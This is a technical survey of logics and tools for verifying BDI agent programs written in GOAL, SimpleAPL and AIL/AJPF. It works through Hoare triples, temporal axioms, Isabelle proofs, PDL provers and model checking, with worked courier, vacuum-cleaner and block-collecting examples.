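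For triples, their theorem says that for any precondition ρ and postcondition σ, the system derives {ρ} S {σ} if and only if the triple is true, where S is an action or an action rule. The proof computes the weakest condition that guarantees σ after S. For an action rule c → do(a), that condition is

(c ∧ w) ∨ (¬c ∧ σ),

where w is the weakest condition that guarantees σ after a. The system can derive the triple that has this weakest condition as its precondition. Any other true triple for S and σ has a precondition that implies it, and so follows by the consequence rule.

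The theorem assumes that the programmer's axioms for the belief-changing actions are complete. This is a large assumption, because those axioms contain everything specific to the application. If the courier's programmer forgets axiom 4, nobody can derive that the courier keeps its goal after a pick. The theorem also covers only triples that are true in every mental state. The verifier has to find an invariant to prove a triple that is true only in the states the program can reach. The triple for the drop rule while the courier is loaded is an example.

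The temporal layer has no completeness theorem. The test for "unless" is exact, but the test for "ensures" is only sufficient, and the paper proves that φ ↦ ψ implies φ → ◇ψ but not the converse. The paper calls its theory of agent programming complete in the sense that it includes both a programming language and a logic for proving things about programs.

### The link to intention logic

Philosophers and computer scientists had developed logics of rational agency before GOAL existed. One of the best known is Cohen and Levesque's intention logic, published in 1990, which analyses an intention as a goal the agent is committed to. Roughly, the agent keeps such a goal until it believes the goal has been achieved or is impossible.

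Hindriks and van der Hoek (2008), in *GOAL Agents Instantiate Intention Logic*, prove that GOAL's verification logic embeds in Cohen and Levesque's intention logic, so a fragment of intention logic can be used to prove properties of GOAL agents. They describe this as a step towards using the standard tools of modal logic, such as model checkers, on agent programs. They also use the connection to add temporally extended goals to GOAL. Ordinary GOAL goals describe only a state to reach, while temporally extended goals can describe a course of events, such as keeping a parcel dry until it is delivered.

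The embedding shows that GOAL agents are instances of the older theory, which answers the criticism that the theory had nothing to do with programs. It does not reduce the work of a proof like the courier's, because the verifier must still establish what picking, moving and dropping do.

### Turning the program into axioms

Hindriks (2010), in *A Verification Logic for GOAL Agents*, drops the Hoare triples and translates the program itself into axioms of a temporal logic. The logic is first-order, so it has variables and quantifiers. It also has an operator ○, "in the next state", and a formula done(a), "the agent has just done a". For the courier's belief that it is holding the parcel, the translation gives:

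□(○bel(held) ↔ (○done(pick) ∨ (bel(held) ∧ ¬○done(drop))))

In words, the courier will believe it is holding the parcel exactly when it has just picked the parcel up, or when it already believed it was holding the parcel and has not just dropped it. This form of axiom comes from Reiter's solution to the frame problem, the problem of stating everything an action leaves unchanged. With one such axiom for each fact, the programmer no longer has to write frame axioms by hand, as the earlier logic required. Other axioms specify the agent's initial beliefs and goal, which actions it may choose, and how its goal changes.

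By the main theorem, the program's runs correspond exactly to the sequences of states that satisfy the axioms. This is what Hindriks means by saying that a logical theory fully represents a GOAL agent. A property is therefore true on all the program's runs exactly when it follows logically from the axioms. However, the definitions contain a numbering error. They attach done(a) to the state in which the agent starts the action, but the axioms are written as if it belonged to the state the action produces. Under the definitions as written, the courier's axioms would require that it could already move before it had picked up the parcel. An implementation of the translation should attach done(a) to the state the action produces.

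The theorem covers only agents with one goal. Listing an agent's goals does not rule out others, and GOAL programs often test for the absence of a goal. Hindriks therefore introduces an operator for "φ is the agent's only goal" and forbids the agent to adopt a second goal while it has one. The single goal may be a conjunction, so the theorem covers the shopping agent, but not a courier that treats each parcel as a separate goal and completes them one at a time.

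The logic also differs from the earlier one in ways that can change the truth of a property:

- Anything that does not follow from the agent's knowledge and beliefs counts as false. An agent with no information about the road therefore believes that the road is not clear, and ¬bel(φ) is equivalent to bel(¬φ).
- The formula goal(φ) can be true of a part of the goal that the agent has already achieved. The earlier Gφ corresponds to goal(φ) ∧ ¬bel(φ).
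- Until is strong, where the earlier logic used the weak version.
- Runs carry no fairness condition, although the agent idles only when it can do nothing else.

Because of this last difference, proving that the courier with a reliable gripper delivers requires no fairness assumption. The courier has exactly one possible action at each stage. An agent with two possible actions could choose the same one forever, and a verifier has to write a fairness assumption into the property to exclude that.

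Hindriks does not prove that the logic is complete. The axioms determine which properties are true of the program, but some true properties may not be derivable from them with the logic's proof rules. He leaves a complete set of proof rules to future work.

### Which limits remain

The most obvious limit is the amount of work. Filling in the two titles turns the shopping agent's four action rules into eight, so seven steps require 56 triples, besides those for the invariants. Hindriks's translation is mechanical and removes the need to write frame axioms, but a person or tool still has to derive the property. Yang and Holvoet, in *Making Model Checking Feasible for GOAL*, observe that the Isabelle version of the original logic has no automated proof process. Their own automatic method avoids manual proof, but only for programs with one agent, one goal and no circular definitions that pass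 through a negation.

The original logic is propositional. The variables in the shopping program are abbreviations, so the verifier must replace them with particular books before proving anything. Proving that a courier delivers any number of parcels would need quantifiers, which Hindriks's 2010 logic has. According to Yang and Holvoet, the Isabelle version they examined lacked them. Neither the original logic nor Hindriks's allows one belief or goal operator inside another, so an agent cannot have the goal of finding something out, such as whether the road is clear.

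Both logics describe a single agent. De Boer and colleagues list communication as a possible extension of GOAL. Hindriks leaves communication out of the version he verifies, though the full language has it. He calls a logic for several cognitive agents a considerable challenge.

Every proof also depends on how the programmer has specified the actions. In the shopping example, de Boer and colleagues assume that their frame axioms are true, and the logic has no rule for testing them against a real web shop. Hindriks's logic allows an action's effect to depend on the agent's beliefs, so that pressing a light switch turns the light on if the agent believes it is off, and off if the agent believes it is on. But an action still has only one effect in each mental state, so neither logic can directly describe a gripper that sometimes slips.

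## Machine-checked proofs for GOAL and 2APL-style agents

A proof assistant is a program that helps a person build a proof and checks every inference. De Boer and colleagues left the seventh step of the shopping agent's proof to the reader, and that step is false. A proof assistant would have exposed the error, because completing the step requires proving a false triple for the rule that sends the agent back to the main page.

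### What remains to be trusted

The work on GOAL uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, in which theorems are a protected data type. Only a small part of the program, the kernel, can create a theorem, and only by applying the basic rules of logic. In *On using Theorem Proving for Cognitive Agent-oriented Programming*, Jensen, Hindriks and Villadsen attribute Isabelle's practical value to this design. They also praise its automatic search for proofs and counterexamples. A bug in the proof search may waste the user's time but cannot create a false theorem, because the kernel still has to check every proof.

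The user has to trust Isabelle's kernel and the definitions, and in practice the definitions are the greater risk. If someone defines one of GOAL's actions wrongly, Isabelle will accept correct proofs about the wrong action. It will also accept a proof of a vacuous property.

### GOAL in Isabelle, layer by layer

Jensen's *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* rebuilds the logic of de Boer and colleagues in Isabelle, from propositional logic up to temporal properties of whole runs. An early version from 2021 covered only formulas about a single mental state and took about 400 lines, while the 2022 version has about 2,400.

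The bottom layer defines mental states. In *Towards Verifying GOAL Agents in Isabelle/HOL*, Jensen represents a mental state as a list of beliefs and a list of goals, and keeps all but one of the conditions that de Boer and colleagues impose. The exception is their rule that the goal base also contains every consequence of a goal, except those the agent already believes. Jensen points out that no finite goal base could satisfy this rule, because a goal has infinitely many consequences. He moves the rule into the meaning of the goal operator, so that Gφ is true when the beliefs do not entail φ and some stored goal does.

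The agent keeps the whole goal "door locked and lights off", so "door locked" counts as a goal again, without any update, once the agent stops believing the door is locked. This fixes the paper version's definition of M, which does not restore such goals.

The same change affects dropping goals. Suppose the agent believes that neither half has been achieved and drops "lights off". In the original, this removes every goal that entails "lights off" and leaves "door locked" as a separate goal. Jensen's version stores only the conjunction, which entails "lights off", so the agent loses both halves. Isabelle can check proofs about either definition, but not which definition GOAL's designers meant.

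Jensen then defines actions and runs, much as the paper version does, followed by Hoare triples. He proves in Isabelle that every proof rule for triples is sound. This proof would have failed with either of the two faults in the printed rules of de Boer and colleagues, the swapped premise and the narrow exception to persistence. Jensen puts the premise in the right order and exempts every drop action from persistence.

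Jensen also requires a proof that at least one belief-update function T satisfies all the programmer's axioms. Without this check, a verifier could use contradictory axioms to prove anything about the action they describe. For example, someone might write that picking gives the courier the belief that it is holding the parcel, and also, as a careless frame axiom, that a courier without this belief still lacks it after a pick. No T satisfies both axioms, because a courier that starts without the belief would have to both have it and lack it after a pick at the depot. The check does not detect axioms that are consistent but describe the gripper wrongly.

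In this set-up, an action is enabled exactly when its action rule's condition is true, and an action that is not enabled changes nothing. An axiom that describes a change must therefore include the whole condition in its precondition. The courier's first axiom, {B(depot ∧ ¬held)} pick {B(depot ∧ held)}, would fail the check. A courier can satisfy the precondition without having the goal "delivered", in which case it cannot pick, so its beliefs don't change and the postcondition is false. Adding G(delivered) to the precondition fixes this.

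The top layer is the temporal logic, with weak until and the operators "unless", "ensures" and "leads to". Jensen proves that "unless" and "ensures" reduce to triples, and that φ ↦ ψ implies φ → ◇ψ. The reduction for "unless" works in both directions because he counts a triple for an action rule as true if it holds at every point on the agent's fair runs. The proof rules do not depend on which states those runs reach, so the verifier still has to supply invariants.

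Jensen proves soundness but not completeness. In the 2021 paper, he explains that he omits completeness for the propositional layer because it is much harder to prove and the later work does not need it.

### The agent that collects a block

Jensen verified an agent from Blocks World for Teams (BW4T), a simulated environment in which agents fetch coloured blocks from rooms and deliver them to a drop zone. The agent has five actions and has to collect one block.

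| Action | Condition | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| Go to room | believes it is in the drop zone; does not believe it is holding a block | in the room |
| Go to block | believes it is in the room; does not believe it is at the block or holding one | at the block |
| Pick up | believes it is at the block; does not believe it is holding one | holding a block |
| Go to drop zone | believes it is in the room and holding a block | in the drop zone |
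| Put down | believes it is in the drop zone and holding a block | block collected |

The property is that an agent that starts in the drop zone with empty hands and the goal of collecting the block will eventually believe it has collected it:

B(in-dropzone) ∧ ¬B(at-block) ∧ ¬B(holding) ∧ G(collect) ↦ B(collect)

The proof has five steps, one for each action. Counted like the courier's proof, it has 25 triples, plus the invariants. The example takes about 1,100 lines of Isabelle and loads in about a minute on a modern laptop, while the framework loads in a few seconds. Jensen does not report working hours. He calls the manual proofs "quite tedious" and says that Isabelle's automation does not suit structures this complex without further work.

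The agent starts with the goal "collect", but none of the five conditions mentions a goal, so it chooses its actions entirely from its beliefs. The example therefore exercises the rules for keeping and achieving goals, but not choosing actions because of goals, which is the feature people use GOAL for.

In *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent*, Jensen started from runnable GOAL code and translated it into the verification logic by hand. In the code, the agent goes to a room only if it has the goal of collecting a block of a colour found there. The hardest part was perception. The action of going to a room has no stated effect in the code, and the agent learns where it is from a percept in the next cycle. The logic has no percepts, so Jensen wrote the new belief into the action as its effect.

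That is accurate only if the environment always behaves as the agent expects. He therefore assumes that the agent is alone, that each action has one fixed outcome and takes no time, and that the agent knows everything about the environment at the start. A BW4T agent normally finds the blocks by entering the rooms, so he codes their positions into its initial beliefs.

GOAL's interpreter takes the first applicable rule by default, while the logic assumes a fair scheduler. This difference does not matter here because Jensen wrote the rules so that no two apply at once.

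The 2022 paper simplifies the agent further and does the translation outside Isabelle. Isabelle has therefore checked that a set of axioms implies the property, but a person must still read the code to judge whether those axioms describe the GOAL program.

### Turning a plan-based program into a formula

2APL agents follow plans, which GOAL's logic does not cover. Alechina, Dastani and colleagues, in *Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs*, work with SimpleAPL, a cut-down relative of 3APL and 2APL. It has beliefs, goals, plans with branches and loops, and rules for adopting plans. It has no variables, messages, event handling or plan repair. Their example is a vacuum cleaner that looks after two rooms, with these rules:

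- **Room 1.** If it has the goal "clean1" and its battery is charged: if in room 1, suck; otherwise move left, then suck.
- **Room 2.** If it has the goal "clean2" and its battery is charged: if in room 2, suck; otherwise move right, then suck.
- **Charge.** If its battery is flat: if in room 2, charge; otherwise move right, then charge.

Sucking cleans whichever room the agent is in and empties the battery. An action cannot run while its precondition is false, and its plan waits. The agent's beliefs are always true and its actions always succeed.

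Alechina and colleagues translate the program into propositional dynamic logic (PDL), in which programs are part of the formulas. [ρ]φ means that φ is true after every complete execution of program ρ, and ⟨ρ⟩φ that φ is true after at least one. A semicolon joins two programs in sequence, ∪ is a choice between them, and φ? is a test that lets execution continue only if φ is true. The room 1 rule becomes:

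(G(clean1) ∧ B(battery))?; ((B(room1)?; suck) ∪ (¬B(room1)?; moveL; suck))

The first test checks whether the agent may adopt the plan, and the rest is the plan. Let *vac* be the choice between the three translated rules. One execution of *vac* adopts one plan and finishes it. One or more repetitions of *vac*, written *vac*⁺, describe an agent that runs its plans one at a time. Alechina and colleagues prove on paper that *vac*⁺ matches the operational semantics, in that the agent can reach a state with no unfinished plans exactly when an execution of *vac*⁺ leads to the same beliefs and goals.

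They call φ → [ρ]ψ a safety property and φ → ⟨ρ⟩ψ a liveness property, though neither term has its usual meaning. [ρ]ψ concerns only the states in which the agent has finished its plans, so something bad could happen halfway through a plan without violating it. It is also true if ρ can never finish. ⟨ρ⟩ψ means only that success is possible, whereas a liveness property normally requires success on every run.

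The authors used two automatic provers, MSPASS for formulas without repetition and PDL-TABLEAU for formulas with it. They report three results for an agent running one plan at a time:

- Starting in room 1 with a charged battery and both goals, the agent can have both rooms clean after three plans: ⟨*vac*³⟩(B(clean1) ∧ B(clean2)). MSPASS proved this almost instantly.
- From the same start, both rooms are clean after every complete execution of three plans: [*vac*³](B(clean1) ∧ B(clean2)).
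- However many plans it completes, an agent that starts with the goal "clean1" still has the goal or believes it has achieved it.

The second result is easy to confirm by hand. The agent can clean room 1, charge and then clean room 2, or it can clean room 2 first. These are the only two orders, and no plan gets stuck in either.

Alechina and colleagues wrote the provers' input by hand, and the printed input for the third result contains an error. Under one of its axioms, an agent that believes room 1 is clean and then cleans room 2 ends up with the goal of cleaning room 1. The result still holds when "goal" is corrected to "belief", but the prover could not have detected the error. A program could generate the axioms instead. The simplest method lists every combination of beliefs and goals, which for this small agent means 64 frame axioms per action. The authors concede that this more or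 less turns theorem proving into model checking.

### The same program with interleaved plans

An agent's execution strategy determines when it adopts plans and in what order it carries out their steps. Under the interleaved strategy, the vacuum cleaner may at any moment adopt another plan or perform the next step of any plan it already has. It may not adopt a second copy of an unfinished plan. Alechina and colleagues warn that plans can then interfere with each other. They do not work out a failure for the vacuum cleaner, but their rules allow this run:

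| Event | Beliefs afterwards | Left of room 1 plan | Left of room 2 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent adopts both cleaning plans | in room 1, battery charged | whole plan | whole plan |
| Both plans test the location | unchanged | suck | move right; suck |
| Room 2 plan moves the agent | in room 2, battery charged | suck | suck |
| Room 1 plan sucks | in room 2, room 2 clean, battery flat | nothing | suck |
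| Agent adopts and completes the charging plan | in room 2, room 2 clean, battery charged | nothing | suck |
| Room 2 plan sucks | in room 2, room 2 clean, battery flat | nothing | nothing |

The agent has now completed three plans, cleaning room 2 twice and room 1 not at all. The room 1 plan tested the location while the agent was in room 1 but performed its action in room 2. When plans run one at a time, nothing can move the agent between the test and the action. The program therefore satisfies "both rooms are clean after three completed plans" under that strategy but violates it when plans are interleaved. The agent can still recover, because it keeps the goal of cleaning room 1 and can charge and try again.

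The agent cannot recover from every interleaving. Suppose both cleaning plans test the location in room 1 as before, but the room 1 plan then sucks straight away. The battery is flat, so the agent adopts the charging plan, which also tests the location and selects a move right. Two plans now have a move right as their next action, which is possible only from room 1. If the room 2 plan moves first, it cannot suck without power, and the charging plan is blocked because it can no longer move right. If the charging plan moves first, it charges the battery, but the room 2 plan can no longer make its move. In both cases the agent stops forever with room 2 dirty.

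To describe interleaving, Alechina and colleagues add an operator ∥ to PDL, where ρ₁ ∥ ρ₂ means that the steps of the two programs may mix in any order. If ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the translated rules, the first failure makes this formula false in the starting state:

[ρ₁ ∥ ρ₂ ∥ ρ₃](B(clean1) ∧ B(clean2))

The second failure cannot make any formula of this kind false, because the square brackets cover only executions that finish, and the stuck agent never finishes its plans. A verifier who relies on such formulas has to rule out blocked plans separately.

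The provers could not have found the first failure either, since neither accepts ∥. One can always rewrite a formula without ∥, but its size may become doubly exponential in that of the original. The reported automated proofs therefore cover only plans that run one at a time.

Alechina, Dastani and colleagues (2008), in *Reasoning about agent execution strategies*, express the strategy in another way. They translate the program once, for both strategies, and give each plan a flag, startᵢ, that is true while the plan is unfinished. The strategies differ only in the axioms for when the agent may adopt plan i, whose rule requires goal κᵢ and belief βᵢ:

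- Interleaved: ¬startᵢ ∧ G(κᵢ) ∧ B(βᵢ)
- One at a time: ¬start₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬startₙ ∧ G(κᵢ) ∧ B(βᵢ)

With this encoding, a verifier can change the strategy without changing the program. The paper suggests that further flags could describe other strategies, such as performing a fixed number of steps from each plan in turn. It argues that one should verify a program under a particular strategy, because most interesting properties depend on the strategy. The vacuum cleaner example supports this, since a proof for plans that run one at a time does not establish anything about the same program on a platform that interleaves them. Running plans one at a time also prevents the agent from responding to a new goal until it has finished its current plan, and one blocked plan blocks the whole agent.

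### Which approach proves more, and about what

The GOAL logic is stronger for showing that an agent will achieve something. It covers infinite runs under an explicit fairness assumption, so φ ↦ ψ guarantees that ψ eventually holds once φ does. A PDL formula covers finished executions, whose length the verifier may have to choose, as with the three plans above. But PDL can express that success is still possible, which GOAL's linear-time logic cannot. GOAL beliefs can be any propositional formulas, and the agent believes everything that follows from them. A SimpleAPL agent looks facts up and treats any missing fact as false. Alechina and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a logic should not assume an agent does reasoning that its interpreter does not perform.

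Neither approach handles variables, multiple agents or actions with uncertain outcomes. Higher-order logic could in principle go further, because it allows statements about all programs of a given kind. Alechina and colleagues mention an earlier system, CASLve, whose developers used the proof assistant PVS to prove that all programs with bounded loops written in the agent language ConGolog terminate. That proof also needed human guidance.

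Verification is more automated for SimpleAPL, where the prover runs without human guidance once the formula and axioms are written. Jensen and colleagues hoped that agent programs would suit proof assistants because the programs are so compact, but the proof for the block-collecting agent took about 220 lines of Isabelle per action. Better automation might reduce that figure considerably, but more realistic agents would also have several routes to the goal, and the proof would have to cover each one.

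Neither approach covers the full language that people run. Jensen's starts with real GOAL code, but a person has to translate it and remove perception. SimpleAPL lacks the events and plan repair that practical 2APL programs depend on. The group returned to changing plans in *Reasoning about Plan Revision in Agent Programs* (Alechina, 2012), which describes an extension of the dynamic logic with an operator for having a plan.

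The two also differ in how much the reader must take on trust. For the block-collecting agent, Isabelle checked both the soundness of the proof rules and the proof that used them. For the vacuum cleaner, the provers checked only the last stage. The proof that the translation matches SimpleAPL's semantics is on paper, and a person typed the axioms and made a small mistake in them.

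## Model checking agent code with AIL and AJPF

To prove a property of a GOAL or SimpleAPL program, someone first had to translate the program by hand, and the translation could be wrong. Program model checking avoids this step because the model checker executes the program itself. For cognitive agent programs, this takes two tools. AIL supplies components for building interpreters, and AJPF explores the runs of a program on such an interpreter.

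### One encoding in place of many

The group behind AIL began with a single language, AgentSpeak. *A Flexible Framework for Verifying Agent Programs* (Dennis, Farwer and colleagues, 2008) describes the earlier method of translating each AgentSpeak program into either Java or Promela, the input language of the model checker Spin. Neither language has beliefs, goals or intentions, so the translators had to represent them with ordinary data types. Dennis and colleagues call this work tedious and error-prone, and say the resulting models were very difficult to understand. Much of the work would have to be repeated for the next agent language.

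Many agent interpreters are written in Java, so one could instead run an existing interpreter in a Java model checker. *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, by Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, gives two reasons against this. The checker would have access only to Java objects, so a property could not refer to beliefs and goals without extra work for each language. The interpreter also includes a lot of irrelevant code, such as its parser, so the check would take too much time and memory.

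AIL's designers therefore wrote Java classes for beliefs, goals, plans and intentions once, and developers build each language's interpreter from these classes. At first, AIL was an intermediate layer with its own operational semantics and reasoning cycle, and translators would compile programs from other languages into it. Farwer and Dennis, in *Translating into an Intermediate Agent Layer*, explain that this was awkward because AIL's reasoning cycle began by selecting an intention, whereas an AgentSpeak agent does this late in its cycle, after it has processed messages, chosen an event and found a plan for it. They let the translator rearrange AIL's stages, but that was still too inflexible. AIL then became a toolkit without its own reasoning cycle, and each interpreter defines the cycle for its language.

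### How AIL represents an agent

An AIL agent's state includes its beliefs, Prolog-style rules for drawing conclusions from them, a plan library, a current intention, its other intentions, the plans that currently apply, an inbox, an outbox and the current stage of the reasoning cycle. It does not include a separate list of goals.

The intention is the most complex of these structures. It is a stack of rows, and each row has four entries:

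| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Event | What led the agent to add the row, such as a commitment to a goal |
| Deed | The next thing to do: perform an action, change a belief, or adopt or drop a goal |
| Guard | A condition that must be true before the agent carries out the deed |
| Unifier | The values of any variables in the row |

The agent works through the stack from the top. When it commits to a subgoal, it adds a row with the special deed "no plan yet", and later replaces that row with the steps of a suitable plan. Because every deed is stored with the event that triggered it, a tool can look up which goal an action serves.

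An AIL plan also has four parts: a triggering event, a prefix, a guard and a body. The prefix describes deeds at the top of the stack that the plan will replace. An AgentSpeak plan responds to an event, while a 3APL rule can use the prefix to revise a half-executed plan. For example, a courier whose next deeds are "move, drop" might notice that it isn't holding the parcel. A plan with that prefix and the guard "not held" would replace those two rows with "pick, move, drop". A GOAL action rule needs only a guard and a body, because it depends on the agent's mental state alone.

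AIL has data types for four kinds of goal. An achieve goal describes something the agent wants to believe, a perform goal is a series of steps to carry out, and a test goal checks a condition. A maintenance goal describes something the agent must keep true, such as a charged battery, but in 2011 AIL had no rules for goals of this kind.

### Assembling an interpreter

AIL comes with ready-made semantic rules, each a Java class with one method that tests whether the rule applies and another that changes the agent's state. Dennis and colleagues list 42 of them, including five templates that define only a condition and two other rules that they mark as untested. To build an interpreter, a developer extends the general agent class, divides the language's reasoning cycle into stages and assigns rules to each stage. If no supplied rule fits, the developer writes a new one.

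AIL has two basic rules for performing an action, and the choice between them can change what the agent does when an action fails. With one, the agent ignores the failure and goes on to the next deed. With the other, it keeps the action on the stack and records a problem with the goal. For example, if a courier's plan is "pick, move, drop" and the pick fails, it would drive off without the parcel under the first rule but stay and deal with the problem under the second.

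For GOAL, Dennis and colleagues used AIL's belief base directly and derived the goal base from the agent's intentions. They represented both action rules and actions as AIL plans. Applying an action required a new rule, which finds the applicable plans, selects one and puts its steps on the intention. Existing rules could then perform the action and update the beliefs.

The GOAL interpreter took about two weeks to write. An interpreter for SAAPL (Simple Abstract Agent Programming Language), a simplified relative of AgentSpeak and 3APL, took about one week. In *Programming Verifiable Heterogeneous Agent Systems*, Dennis and Fisher report that the supplied rules were less reusable than they had hoped, because many still contained details specific to Gwendolen. For example, the rule for adding a belief also created an intention to react to it. SAAPL agents do not do this, so Dennis and Fisher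 wrote a simpler version of the rule.

The people who built these interpreters had also designed the toolkit, and both languages are small. AIL's design started from AgentSpeak and 3APL, but their interpreters, under way in 2008, were still unfinished in 2011. Two weeks is therefore a poor estimate for a newcomer or for a language with as many features as 2APL.

### Java PathFinder and what AJPF adds

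Java PathFinder (JPF) is an open-source model checker for compiled Java programs. It runs a program on its own virtual machine, which in turn runs on an ordinary Java virtual machine. An ordinary machine follows one execution, but when a program can continue in more than one way, JPF's machine saves the state, tries one option and later returns to try the others. This happens when several threads could run next, or when the program makes a non-deterministic choice, such as whether the courier's gripper slips. If JPF reaches a state it has already explored, it goes back to the most recent choice with an untried option. The search can finish only if the number of states is finite.

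By default, JPF looks for deadlocks, failed assertions and unhandled exceptions. The open-source version cannot check temporal properties, so AJPF's developers added support for them. AJPF provides the property specification language, a controller that runs the agents and tests properties, and a listener, which is an object that JPF notifies as the search proceeds.

The controller puts each agent in its own thread. JPF's search is not limited to fair schedules, so it includes runs in which one agent occupies the processor forever and the others never act. An interpreter therefore needs a rule that puts an agent to sleep when it has nothing to do. Otherwise, the checker can return counterexamples in which an idle agent keeps running and blocks the others. Dennis and colleagues added a "wait for" deed to AIL for the same reason, so that an agent can suspend an intention until it has a particular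 belief.

AJPF can also check agents whose language has no AIL interpreter. The developer must implement two Java interfaces, one for a single agent and one for the whole system, including a method that reports whether the agent believes a given formula. In principle this would work even for JACK, a commercial set of Java classes for building agents, which has no formal semantics, but Dennis and colleagues doubt that it would work in practice because such code lacks AIL's measures for keeping the number of states small.

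### Turning the property into an automaton

AJPF looks for a run that violates the property, meaning one that satisfies the property's negation. It first converts the negation into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite runs. Some of the automaton's states are marked as accepting, and it accepts a run if it can visit at least one of them infinitely often while reading the run.

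The negation of the property ◇B(courier, delivered) is □¬B(courier, delivered), which means that the courier never believes it has delivered. The automaton for this negation needs only one state, an accepting state with a single transition back to itself that is available only while the courier lacks the belief. The automaton accepts a run if the courier never forms the belief, and otherwise rejects it because no transition is available once the belief forms.

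The property □(B(damaged) → ◇B(returned)) needs an automaton with two states. Its negation is that at some moment the courier believes the parcel is damaged, and from then on never believes it has returned the parcel. The automaton starts in a non-accepting state, where it can always remain. Whenever the courier believes "damaged" but not "returned", the automaton may also move to an accepting state, where it can stay only while the courier does not believe "returned". Two transitions are possible at such a moment, so AJPF keeps a set of the states the automaton could be in.

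The automaton runs inside JPF's virtual machine, alongside the agents. Each state that JPF stores therefore combines a program state with an automaton state, and the graph of these combined states is called the product automaton. Since there are finitely many combined states, every infinite run eventually repeats one. A violating infinite run exists exactly when the search can reach a loop that contains an accepting state.

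Bordini and colleagues describe the test as a search for a loop of only accepting states. This test works for the two properties above but would miss some violations of ◇□φ, "φ eventually becomes true and stays true". If φ keeps switching between true and false, the run violates this property, but the automaton keeps entering and leaving its accepting state. Anyone who needs to check such a property should first try the tool on a small program known to violate it.

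### One check, step by step

A check proceeds as follows:

1. AJPF loads the agent program and the property. A parser turns the program into AIL data structures, and AJPF turns the negated property into an automaton. The controller combines both with a Java model of the environment.
2. The controller runs one agent through one complete reasoning cycle.
3. AJPF tests the beliefs, goals and other basic formulas in the property against the current state. To test a belief, it calls the agent's own consequence method.
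4. The automaton moves to the states that the results allow.
5. If no automaton state is left, nothing that follows on this branch can violate the property, so the listener ends the branch. If the search has found an accepting loop, the listener reports a violation. Otherwise the controller runs another cycle.
6. When a branch ends, JPF restores the most recent state with an untried choice and continues from there.

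AJPF tests the property only after complete cycles, which keeps the number of states down but misses any belief that the agent gains and loses within one cycle. To catch such beliefs, a verifier has to add tests within the cycle.

The courier might look like this in Gwendolen. Its initial goal is "delivered", and it has four plans:

- To achieve "delivered", if at the depot and not holding the parcel: pick.
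- To achieve "delivered", if at the depot and holding the parcel: move.
- To achieve "delivered", if at the customer's and holding the parcel: drop.
- If there is a problem with the goal "delivered": do nothing.

Under Dennis and Farwer's semantics, the commitment to achieve "delivered" stays at the bottom of the stack until the courier believes it has delivered. After each successful action, the courier returns to that commitment and looks for a new plan. After a failed action, the fourth plan removes the problem and the courier tries the action again.

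Suppose JPF first tries the option in which the pick succeeds. The courier commits to its goal in the first cycle, picks up the parcel in the second, moves in the fourth and drops the parcel in the sixth. In the third and fifth cycles, it returns to its commitment. After the drop, it perceives that the parcel has been delivered. The automaton has no transition for this belief, so the listener ends the branch, and JPF returns to the second cycle to try a failed pick. The table shows what follows, leaving out the short-lived intentions that signal new perceptions.

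| Cycle | What the courier does | Intention afterwards (event: deed), top row first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commits to the goal | goal: no plan yet; start: achieve "delivered" |
| 2 | Adopts the first plan; the pick fails | problem: no plan yet; goal: pick; start: achieve "delivered" |
| 3 | Handles the problem by doing nothing | goal: pick; start: achieve "delivered" |
| 4 | Tries again; the pick fails | problem: no plan yet; goal: pick; start: achieve "delivered" |

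JPF reaches another choice in cycle 4. If the pick succeeds this time, the courier reaches the same state as after a successful first attempt, and JPF has already explored everything that follows. If the pick fails, the courier's beliefs and intention are the same as after cycle 2. The automaton has been in its accepting state throughout, so the search has found an accepting loop. AJPF reports the violation, and the counterexample is the first two cycles followed by cycles 3 and 4 repeated forever.

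In the earlier four-state table, this loop was a single transition from q0 to itself. Here it passes through two states, because the program's state also records what the courier is about to do. The loop closes only because the state doesn't record failed picks. If the courier counted its failures without limit, every failure would produce a new state and the search might never end.

To exclude the loop, the verifier can assume that repeated picks eventually succeed, or the programmer can change the program. Suppose the courier gives up after three failures and adds the belief "failed". The property ◇(B(courier, delivered) ∨ B(courier, failed)) then holds without any assumption about the gripper. But if the courier dropped its goal after the first failure and had nothing else to do, AJPF would still report a violation of the original property. The listener checks whether the automaton is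 in an accepting state when a run ends, and here it would be.

### Which languages have interpreters

In 2011, Dennis and colleagues listed working interpreters for Gwendolen, GOAL, SAAPL and ORWELL, a language for programming the norms of agent organisations. Interpreters for AgentSpeak and 3APL were in development. The list did not include 2APL.

There is no published sign that 2APL was added later. *The MCAPL Framework including the Agent Infrastructure Layer and Agent Java Pathfinder* (Dennis, 2018) describes MCAPL (Model Checking Agent Programming Languages), the package that includes AIL and AJPF. It gives the package's chief languages as Gwendolen, GOAL and EASS, a variant of Gwendolen for autonomous systems that combine an agent with conventional control software. The MCAPL website listed the same three as the chief languages in January 2026. These lists do not rule out an unlisted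 2APL interpreter, but anyone who wants to check a 2APL program with AJPF will probably have to write an interpreter first, including rules for plan repair and for running several plans at once.

AIL may not support every feature of a listed language. The GOAL interpreter described in 2011, for example, follows the small language that de Boer and colleagues defined. Dennis and colleagues wanted more complete parsers so that users could easily import programs written for other implementations. Anyone verifying an existing GOAL program should first check that AIL's parser accepts it and that AIL supports every feature it uses.

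### Agents in different languages

AJPF's controller only requires each agent to provide methods for certain tasks, such as running one cycle and testing a belief. Agents can implement these methods differently, so a system can contain agents written in different languages, provided they share an environment.

Dennis and Fisher built such a system from one Gwendolen agent, one SAAPL agent and one GOAL agent. The agents used a simple form of the Contract Net protocol, in which a manager finds another agent to carry out a task. The manager asks the other agents in turn, an agent volunteers if and only if it can do the task, and the manager accepts the first offer. A new belief can trigger a plan in Gwendolen but not in SAAPL, so the SAAPL agent needed a special "react" event whenever it received information in a message.

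The full model checker was still under development when Dennis and Fisher described this system. Dennis and colleagues later stated that they had verified it with AJPF, but their detailed results cover only systems written entirely in Gwendolen. The example therefore shows that mixed systems are possible, but not how well the method works on larger ones. In a mixed system, B(ag, f) uses each agent's own definition of belief, so the same formula can mean different things for two agents.

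### Does the interpreter match the language?

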